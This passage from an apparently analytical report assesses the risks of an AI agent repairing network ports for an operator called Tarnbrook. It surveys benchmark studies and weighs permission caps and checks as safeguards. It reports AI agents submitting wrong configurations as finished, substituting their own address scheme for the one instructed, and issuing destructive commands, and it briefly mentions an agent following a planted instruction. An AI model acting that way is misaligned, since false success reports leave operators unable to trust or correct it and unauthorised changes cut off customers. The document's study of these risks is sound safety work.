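The main objection to this work is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. Even after Tarnbrook makes every repair in the table, the agent could reset a healthy port with a valid approval, or reapply a template when the fault is a damaged cable.

There is evidence of this problem in software work. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), leading coding agents averaged over 95% accuracy on ordinary tasks, but succeeded without causing unintended harm only 37.0% of the time. The researchers curated the tasks, so the 37.0% isn't an estimate of how often agents would do so in everyday work.

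Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measured something similar on networks, all of them in emulated or simulated ones.

*NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), first released as NetPress, generated thousands of tasks that involved planning data centres, repairing routing and fixing the rules that govern traffic between services. It scored the final result separately from the safety of each step. In one unsafe step, an agent assigned wrong addresses and broke working connections. Two agents looked about equally safe on 150 traffic-rule tasks, but one was noticeably less safe on 2,000.

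In *NetAgentBench*, Twabi, Ding and Kondo (2026) gave four models up to 100 turns to configure or repair small networks. They counted "meltdowns", which included repeating one command four times in a row, issuing three destructive commands within a run of five, and submitting work that was mostly wrong.

*NetConfArena* used router makers' own software and recorded how often an agent submitted a wrong configuration as finished. This measure is closest to the objection, because in such cases every command may be valid and the agent reports success. In one case, an agent replaced the addresses in its instructions with its own scheme, which was consistent but wrong.

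Protogeros and colleagues asked nine models to repair 231 sets of faults in simulated networks of 20 to 754 devices, using a single prompt for each. They measured new faults with this ratio:

new-fault score = newly broken ÷ (fixed + still broken + newly broken)

Each term counts required behaviours, such as one router being able to reach a particular destination. A score of 8.6% therefore doesn't mean the model broke 8.6% of the network.

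*Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same faults, but let them read files selectively and edit in steps. In some runs, the models could also use a formal checker, a program that works out how traffic would flow under a proposed configuration.

| Study | Models | Success | Errors and violations |
|---|---|---|---|
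| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, in five agents | Averages of 13% to 38% on large test sets | About 35% of tasks safe at every step |
| Twabi and colleagues | GPT-5 and three open models | 24.0% for GPT-5, 5.3% to 12.0% for the others | Meltdowns in 38.7% of GPT-5's runs and 21.3% to 29.3% of the others' |
| *NetConfArena* | Two Qwen3 and two DeepSeek-V4 models | 4.6% to 85.2% | Wrong configuration submitted as finished in 3.3% to 46.0% of runs |
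| Protogeros and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus | At most 25.5% fully repaired | New-fault scores of 2.0% to 13.9% |
| Asadli and colleagues | GPT-5 mini and three open models | GPT-5 mini restored up to 49.1% of broken behaviour | GPT-5 mini's new-fault score was 4.4% without the checker and 1.3% with it |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a ranking. Some of the figures are also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues give average correctness as 24% in one place and 44% in another. Twabi and colleagues state that they ran each of five tasks 25 times, but 75 runs per model works out to 15 runs per task. GPT-5's 60% success on the basic task would then be nine runs out of 15. Its success rates on the harder tasks were 13.3% and 16.7%.

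More capable models weren't always safer. GPT-5 had both the most successes and the most meltdowns, which Twabi and colleagues attribute to its longer and more ambitious attempts. But Claude 4.5 Opus fully repaired nearly as many cases as GPT-5.2 (24.3% against 25.5%), and an operator could reasonably prefer it because its new-fault score was only 3.5%.

#### What the rates mean for Tarnbrook

These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which would probably succeed more often. The tasks are also much harder than Tarnbrook's, because configuring routing across several devices leaves far more room for error than reapplying a template to one port. And the studies mostly tested agents without the controls an inspector examines. *NetConfArena*, for example, leaves out rollback.

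The rates therefore can't predict Tarnbrook's, but they do show that an operator shouldn't assume a rate of zero. Even at 3.3%, the lowest rate in *NetConfArena*, an agent making 20 repairs a day would make about 20 wrong ones in 30 days, and a perfect gate could let all of them through.

### The capability-assurance gap

Bilal and colleagues find that published evidence is fairly strong for agents that search and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that make changes. They call this the capability-assurance gap.

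Of the 185 works in their evidence base, 28 directly evaluate language models on operational tasks, and only three of those mainly evaluate safety or assurance. Eight of the 13 operational systems only read or diagnose, and six of those have evidence from production. The other five can draft or make changes. Only one of these has evidence from an operational case, and researchers tested the other four in controlled settings.

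Bilal and colleagues treat the gap as a qualitative conclusion because the counts are small and companies don't publish everything they run. They also didn't have two people screen each work independently. A lack of published tests doesn't show that an operator's controls fail, but it does mean Tarnbrook can't cite published results as proof that agents like its own are safe. If Tarnbrook tested its whole sequence from proposal to rollback, it would have a kind of evidence that hasn't been published for any of the 13 systems.

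Zhang and colleagues argue that trust depends on aligning what a system can infer, what it can verify and what it has authority to execute. By that standard, a more capable model would justify more authority only if Tarnbrook also got better at checking the agent's changes.

### How far configuration limits the damage

The reply to the objection is that a sound configuration limits the damage however often the model is wrong:

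most customers affected = changes per hour × customers per change × hours until someone stops the agent

With the approved cap of 20 changes an hour and one customer per port, a bad three-hour run can affect at most 60 customers. This maximum is the same whether the model misread a log, followed a planted instruction or came from a new supplier last week. With the faulty cap, it would be 600. If the agent had a route to the core routers, a bad run could affect every Tarnbrook customer.

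This is a strong reply for an agent with narrow permissions, and it is the main reason to inspect the configuration. It gets weaker as the permitted actions get broader. Protogeros and colleagues created faults by editing an average of 0.44% of configuration lines, yet the worst fault altered almost half of the network's required behaviours. If Tarnbrook later lets its agent adjust routing on the core routers, one permitted change could cut off a town, and a cap of 20 changes an hour would offer little protection.

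Stronger checks on each change would help, but only for the behaviour they cover. Bilal and colleagues recommend reducing an agent's autonomy when tests cover little of what a change touches. They also describe cases in which two changes pass every check but send some traffic along different paths. The checks can't show which change the operator wanted, so the agent should ask the operator.

Checks can also leave more faults unrepaired. When GPT-5 mini could use the formal checker, it caused fewer new faults but restored only 40.8% of broken behaviour, compared with 45.2% without the checker. Asadli and colleagues suggest that the extra checking made it more cautious. Not attempting a repair also harms a customer who is already offline.

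The formula counts customers but doesn't measure how much each one depends on the connection. A single port might serve a hospital. Tarnbrook could exclude such ports from the allowlist if its inventory identifies them.

A cap also misses errors that accumulate slowly. Twenty wrong repairs spread over a month would never trigger the hourly limit, and each would have a complete set of matching records. To find them, Tarnbrook has to check whether repairs worked, for example by tracking which customers report the same fault again within a week.

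Configuration limits have the least effect on the agent's advice. *CTBench* (2026), which tests telecom troubleshooting on recorded device outputs, concludes that current agents "remain far from reliable", especially when they can see only part of the network. Suppose Tarnbrook's agent, now read-only, wrongly blames a healthy core router for a fault. An engineer who trusts the diagnosis could restart that router with full rights and a valid change record, and none of the limits on the agent would apply.
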